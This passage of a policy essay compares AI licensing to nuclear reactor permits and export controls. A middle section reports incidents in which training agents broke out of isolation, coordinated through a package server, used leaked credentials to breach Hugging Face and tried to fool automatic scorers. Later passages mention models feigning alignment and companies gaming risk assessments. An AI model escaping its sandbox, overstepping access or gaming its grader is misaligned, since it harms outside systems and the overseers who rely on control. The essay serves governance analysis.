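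The control could have kept a developer from sending weights to a careless partner abroad, but it had large gaps. It would not have stopped anyone from stealing weights. Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published one. If the largest open-weight model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to train, an American company could have exported a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 to any country without a license. A foreign developer could presumably have weakened the American control by publishing a larger model.

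The rule went furthest with foreign developers, because it also placed weights trained abroad under American jurisdiction if the developer had used certain American chips or equipment. It could have covered a distilled rival if the rival's training reached 10^26 operations, but the developer could have avoided the rule by publishing the weights. The exemption therefore rewarded developers for doing so, even though no later license could undo publication.

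The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it, including its general control on weights, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). BIS can still single out a particular model, as it did with Fable and Mythos in June 2026.

The replacement attaches to chips and the data centers that use them. It binds anyone who possesses the hardware, including operators that had no part in importing it. Existing data centers that provide significant computing to restricted companies have 90 days to get a license. WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this, since Congress never passed the remote access bill that the bureau had supported. If the rule stands, it will make large distillation and training projects harder for Chinese companies that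 rent computing abroad. Someone running fewer than 58 copies of a stolen model would not reach the threshold.

### Registration and security before training

Hadfield says that suspending a model's registration could work as an "off-switch", because commercial buyers would have to check it. Registration would affect businesses that use a distilled or foreign model, which the licenses in the table mostly don't. If K3 lost its registration, American companies could no longer legally buy access to it, even though the US government could not give Moonshot orders.

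A business that has downloaded the weights can keep using them without contacting a seller, and Hadfield leaves open whether the duty to check should apply to internal use. A regulator could extend the duty to internal use by large companies and check compliance during ordinary audits. Most of these companies would probably comply, since they have lawyers and care about their reputations. Criminals would ignore the duty, so registration would reduce accidents with a suspended model more than it would reduce deliberate attacks.

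Security conditions aim to prevent copying. Wiblin suggests that Congress could bar companies from training more powerful models until they fix the weaknesses that allow weights to be stolen. A training-run permit or a developer license could include this condition, and outside teams could test compliance by trying to steal a file. The condition has to apply before a theft, since a company that improves its security afterward protects only its next model. It would not prevent distillation or deliberate publication.

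*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further by proposing model locking. Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and researchers could test the model only in authorized environments until an oversight body issued a key, which might require several parties to agree. A stolen file would be useless without the key, which comes close to the tie between an aircraft and its certificate. But developers would have to train on chips with the lock, and the keys would become a target for thieves. The lock would have no further effect once the oversight body allowed the weights to be published unencrypted.

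### What would show whether a license can outlast publication

The first question is where people run the published models they misuse. For each serious case, investigators could record whether the offender used a commercial service, rented chips or owned the hardware. If most offenders use commercial services, a license for those services would still stop many of them after a model is published, but it would stop very few if most use their own servers.

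As an experiment, regulators could also ask the main American hosts to stop offering one published model for a month, then track how much of its use moved to foreign hosts or private servers. They would learn how far a suspension could reduce ordinary use, but less about its effect on criminals, who have more reason to move.

The most important test is whether others can undo a model's safeguards. Before a developer published a model, the regulator could give independent teams the weights, one eight-chip server and a month to restore the dangerous abilities the developer claimed to have removed. The teams should also try combining the model with other public models and tools. If they failed, and later teams with better methods failed too, a model license could set conditions that kept working after publication. If a team succeeded in a week, the regulator would have to judge the model as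 if it had no safeguards.

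## Permits to build and licenses to operate

A regulator cannot fully test a model until the developer has paid to train it. Nuclear regulators face a similar problem, because nobody can fully test a reactor before it is built. The United States has tried approving reactors in two steps, with a permit to build and a license to operate, and later in a single step.

### The construction permit and the operating license

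On the older route, a company applies to the NRC for a construction permit. The application describes the site, the main features of the design and the accidents the plant must withstand. The NRC may grant the permit before the design is complete if the missing details can reasonably wait and the agency has reasonable assurance that the company will settle the open safety questions before construction ends. The commission must hold a hearing even if nobody objects.

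The rules also define when construction starts. Since 2007, a company has been able to clear land and dig without a permit, but it needs one to lay the foundations of structures that matter to safety.

As the plant nears completion, the company applies for an operating license and submits a final safety analysis. Inspectors check that the finished plant matches the approved design, and the company must show that it has trained operators and workable emergency plans. People living nearby can ask for another hearing. In the 1980s the NRC usually let a new plant load fuel and run tests at up to 5 percent of full power before deciding whether to allow full power.

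Companies still use this route. In December 2023 the NRC gave Kairos Power a construction permit for Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee. Part 53 is only an alternative to this route, though the overhaul the NRC proposed in July may change the older rules.

When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, no American company had run a commercial nuclear plant, and engineers expected to finish their designs while building. If the government had demanded full proof of safety at the start, few companies could have begun. The government could safely wait for that proof because a reactor without fuel cannot have a nuclear accident. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, and the most dangerous substances form once the chain reaction starts.

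### Whether money already spent makes refusal unlikely

The Supreme Court considered the weakness of this system in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, had given a group of companies a permit to build Fermi 1, an experimental reactor on Lake Erie between Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's own safety advisers had said they lacked the information to be sure it could run safely there. Labor unions challenged the permit, and a federal appeals court agreed that the AEC had to find the reactor safe to operate before anyone built it.

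The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan's majority opinion held that the AEC could wait until the operating license to make its full safety finding, and that the company was building at its own risk. Justice William O. Douglas argued in dissent that momentum would favor the company once it had invested millions, and that no agency "wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'"

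The AEC licensed Fermi 1 in 1963. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident does not prove that the money swayed the AEC, which might have licensed the plant anyway.

The best test of Douglas's argument came in January 1984, when an NRC licensing board refused an operating license for Commonwealth Edison's nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it had no confidence in the company's supervision of its contractors' quality control. It was the first time a board had refused a license to an essentially complete plant. In May an appeal board sent the case back for more evidence, including the results of a program to reinspect the contractors' work. The licensing board approved the plant in October.

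Judging by the Byron case, refusals at this stage seem rare and tend not to last. But the NRC could impose heavy losses without refusing a license. In 1982 it stopped safety-related work at the Zimmer plant in Ohio because of poor quality control. In 1984, with the plant about 97 percent complete, its owners decided to burn coal there instead.

Sunk costs should weigh less on an AI regulator than on a nuclear one. A reactor has only one use, so refusing it an operating license can waste billions of dollars. A training run of 10^26 operations costs $56 million at the price assumed earlier, and the chips can be used for other work the next day. The developer can also keep the weights while it tries to fix the model. The delay could still hurt the developer, because competitors may catch up within months. Officials would probably hear more about falling behind a rival company, or China, than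 about wasted money.

A large data center costs much more than one training run, so it is closer to Douglas's white elephant. But if it lost its license for AI training, its owner could still rent it out for other computing.

### One license, with a check before fuel

By the 1980s the two-step system had made reactors slow and expensive to finish. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC added requirements that companies had to build into half-finished plants. Opponents could also raise safety questions both at the construction hearing and before operation. In 1989 the NRC created a combined license, which gives permission to build a reactor and conditional permission to operate it. A federal appeals court upheld it in 1992, and Congress wrote it into law that year.

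A company can prepare for a combined license by getting a site approved early. It can also use a standard design that the NRC has certified in a regulation that any applicant may cite. The license lists inspections and tests, each with a result that the finished plant must achieve, such as a minimum flow from an emergency pump.

The company must notify the NRC at least 270 days before it plans to load fuel. Neighbors can then ask for a hearing, but only on whether the plant meets, or will meet, the listed criteria. The company may not load fuel until the commission finds that the plant meets every criterion.

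In February 2012, the NRC issued combined licenses for two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia. It made the required finding for the first in August 2022, and the operator loaded fuel that October.

A combined license settles most of the argument about safety before the company spends most of its money. This works only if somebody can write down in advance what a safe plant will look like. AI developers are closer to the position of reactor builders in 1956 than in 2012, because nobody can list, before a frontier training run starts, the test results that would prove the finished model safe. That favors separate permissions to build and to operate, but the nuclear version of this system assumes that building is harmless.

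### Matching the four AI licenses to the reactor system

A training-run permit resembles a construction permit because officials judge an incomplete plan. Unlike a half-built reactor, which cannot generate power, a half-trained model already works, though less capably than the finished one would. A thief could take a saved copy and continue training it elsewhere.

A developer license, like an operating license, would involve a review of the company's managers, procedures and security. But the NRC licenses a company to run one particular reactor, while a developer license would cover models that nobody has designed yet, so an airline certificate is a closer match.

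A data center license resembles the approval of a nuclear site and the plant on it, because inspectors can visit both and neither can move. But the hazard in a reactor stays in the building, while model weights can leave a data center in minutes. The same chips can also train a weather model one week and a hacking agent the next, so regulators learn little about the danger inside a data center by approving the building.

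A model license resembles the NRC's certification of a standard reactor design in that both approve a pattern for others to copy. But the NRC can certify a design that exists only on paper, and certification doesn't allow anyone to build or run a reactor. An AI regulator would be approving a finished model, and every copy of it would work immediately. Someone who stole the weights of a trillion-parameter model could run it on about eight chips, whereas someone who stole a reactor's drawings would still need uranium, years of work and billions of dollars.

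### Models that acted on outside systems before release

A reactor is built before it runs, but AI developers run a model as part of building it. During much of post-training, the model works on practice tasks, often using its own computer.

OpenAI's technical report on the July breach of Hugging Face describes incidents in training runs two months earlier. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach. It tried and failed to get online by attacking an internal server that supplied software packages. Within a week, agents in other runs were leaving one another messages on that server, and by May 26 some had used a flaw in it to get online. That day, other agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed and used them to create files on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected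 to the July breach.

In late June, agents in a hacking test took control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The server failed on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the problems it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were on the internet again the next day, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until July 19.

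A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that was also involved.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the July events at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received unintentionally impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer.

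METR's report has limits. OpenAI could redact information that was not public, and the investigators relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. The investigation did not cover the May training incidents, so the public account of them comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI had little reason to invent them, since they make it look worse.

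A similar incident followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI stopped the run.

These incidents do not show that every model in training is dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents shared login credentials that should have been separate, and that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. Better isolation might have made the same training harmless, much as a thick-walled building contains a reactor accident. But the isolation has to work before training starts, and a construction permit does not normally require working containment when construction begins.

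Testing adds to the difficulty because testers switch off some of a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. OpenAI had done this for its hacking tests in July. The company says the guardrails on its commercial products would have recognized the attack as unsafe. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) noted that some of the riskiest behavior can appear during pre-release testing. A licensing law that required more of these tests would create more opportunities for accidents, so it should set isolation standards for the tests as well as for the product.

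The premise that building is harmless holds in early pretraining, when a model only predicts text and has no tools, and a stolen checkpoint would be of limited use. The danger grows as the model becomes more capable and developers start letting it act.

### What corresponds to loading fuel

Fuel loading is a good point at which to require an operating license because it happens on a known date, inspectors watch it, and no nuclear accident can happen before it. No step in AI development has all three features.

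| Event | New danger | Can the developer undo it? | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the first highly capable checkpoint | Theft | Yes, by deleting it, unless someone has copied it | No |
| Giving the model tools | Attacks on other computers | It can disconnect the tools, but not reverse the damage | Only with access to company logs |
| Using the model for AI research | Faster development of stronger models, or sabotage of them | Only partly, because the results remain | Only with access to company records |
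| Selling access | Misuse by customers | Yes, for future use | Yes |
| Publishing the weights | Misuse beyond anyone's control | No | Yes |

Of these, giving the model tools comes closest to loading fuel. Every incident described above happened after that point. The developer also chooses when to do this, so a regulator could inspect the isolation beforehand. A workable rule might apply the first time a model above the permit threshold can run code on a machine that has any connection, direct or indirect, to another system. The package server in OpenAI's case would have counted as a connection.

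The rule would need to name a capability as well as a compute threshold, so that it also covered distilled models. Developers add tools all the time, and officials could not approve each one. Officials could instead approve a type of isolated environment once and let the developer use it for many models until something went wrong.

The old 5 percent stage is also worth copying. METR says OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, which together achieved things they could not have achieved alone. A developer could instead start with a hundred agents while outside testers try to break the isolation and check whether the logs catch every escape attempt, then add more agents after passing these tests.

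The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island ran briefly at low power from 1985. State and local officials thought nobody could evacuate the area safely, and the plant never ran commercially. The low-power tests had made it radioactive, and dismantling it cost well over $100 million. Deleting an AI model that failed its early tests would be far cheaper, provided the developer could prove that no copies remained.

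### Proposals for approval in stages

Before any of these incidents, Smith (2024), a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, divided the process into three licenses in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*. In his example, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would apply for a development license to train a frontier model in one of those data centers, and later for a license to offer the model to customers.

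Smith also described simpler arrangements. The government could issue one license before development and attach conditions that last through deployment. Or it could require only a deployment license and make it depend on how safely the developer had trained the model. The second arrangement would have Douglas's problem, because officials would be refusing a finished product. The license would also come too late if somebody had already stolen the weights, a danger Smith himself raised against deployment-only rules.

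OpenAI would not have needed Smith's deployment license for its prototype, because the prototype was never going to customers. The development license would have applied only if Congress had defined development to include testing and internal use after training.

*AI Regulation*, Avin's blueprint for domestic rules, proposes more stopping points. A developer would need permission to train a high-risk model, and training a very-high-risk model without permission would be a serious crime. Once permitted, the developer would build a small version and submit it to outside evaluators, then train progressively larger versions and submit checkpoints during training. Unexpected dangerous behavior would stop development and trigger a report to the regulator. Starting small partly answers the sunk-cost argument, since officials can refuse before the developer has spent most of its money.

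Avin lists problems the blueprint does not address, including a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims and shows no sign of this between one step and the next.

The newest outline comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In June he wanted mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation that would apply much earlier in a model's life:

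- Developers would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test and audit the models. The government could block a release, and could also block training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.
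- Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the wait.
- The government would control the pace of development. It could limit the compute spent on AI research, or block models that reached certain abilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei prefers the second version of the last principle because it rewards companies for making models safer, according to ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026). It also comes closest in his outline to a combined license, since officials would set the required safeguards before the model existed. Such criteria seem feasible for security, because a regulator can say in advance that hired hackers must fail to steal the weights. It is much harder to specify a test showing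 that a model will not turn against its developer.

| Proposal | Before training | During training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's three licenses | Data center license and development license | Regular tests | No separate license | Deployment license |
| Avin's blueprint | Permission for high-risk models | Outside tests of a small version and later checkpoints | No separate permission | Tests by experts, and a judgment that benefits outweigh risks |
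| Amodei's outline | Developer's risk assessment | Government may block | Developer's risk assessment, and government may block | Mandatory testing, and government may block |

Amodei's outline covers more stages than Smith's but is less strict at the start. Under Smith's, a developer cannot begin training until an official agrees. Under Amodei's principles as written, a developer could begin after completing its own assessment unless the government stepped in, so the early checks are closer to a power to halt than to a construction permit.

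The critics mostly doubt that the checks would be strict enough. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the risk assessments but expects that a determined company could game them. Common Dreams quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. They warn that approving models case by case could give companies "a stamp of approval" for dangerous work, because nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI liked much of the essay but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was its own draft, which would restrict the government's power to block models.

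Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, agrees that disputed judgments are unavoidable but would rather have the government make them than the companies. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the group's forecasting model to estimate that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested a much longer wait, perhaps nine months.

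Anthropic has already adopted two milder measures. It is trying out a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment with the company's intentions. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

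Lifland estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, while the 14-day wait would postpone the automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept applying it. Both estimates are uncertain and come from a model that assumes AI will greatly speed up AI research. If they are roughly right, a regulator that wants to slow development should pay more attention to internal use than to the start of pretraining. A permit before pretraining would still be useful for making sure that security is in place before the weights exist.

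Outsiders cannot easily check either measure. They can see when a company starts building a reactor, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The blog also points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Embedded evaluators could check those decisions, and a data center operator's usage records could show when a large run began.

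### What would settle where the line should fall

The most useful evidence would be a public record of serious incidents, sorted by what the developer was doing at the time: pretraining, post-training, testing, using the model internally or selling it. OpenAI's reports describe several cases from post-training and testing, but they cover only one company, which investigated itself closely. If other companies' incidents also begin when models get tools, the main approval should come just before that step. If they mostly begin when customers use the models, a license at release would do more good than the 2026 cases suggest.

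Testers could use saved checkpoints to study the same question without waiting for accidents. They could take checkpoints from different stages of an existing model's training, briefly post-train each one, and see which could break out of a copy of OpenAI's July test environment that had no connection to the real internet. The result would show roughly by what point in training the isolation has to be ready. Testers could also ask a team to finish training a checkpoint, as a thief would, and compare the cost with training from scratch. If a checkpoint from halfway through saved most of the expense, security would have to be in place before pretraining starts.

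To test the sunk-cost argument, the regulator under a two-step law could publish how often it refused or delayed finished models, compared with how often it refused applications to train. A low refusal rate for finished models could mean that the early reviews had worked, so outside experts would also need to examine a sample of the approved models and say which ones they would have refused. If they would regularly have refused the most expensive models, Douglas's worry would apply to AI too, and the regulator should make more of the decision before training.
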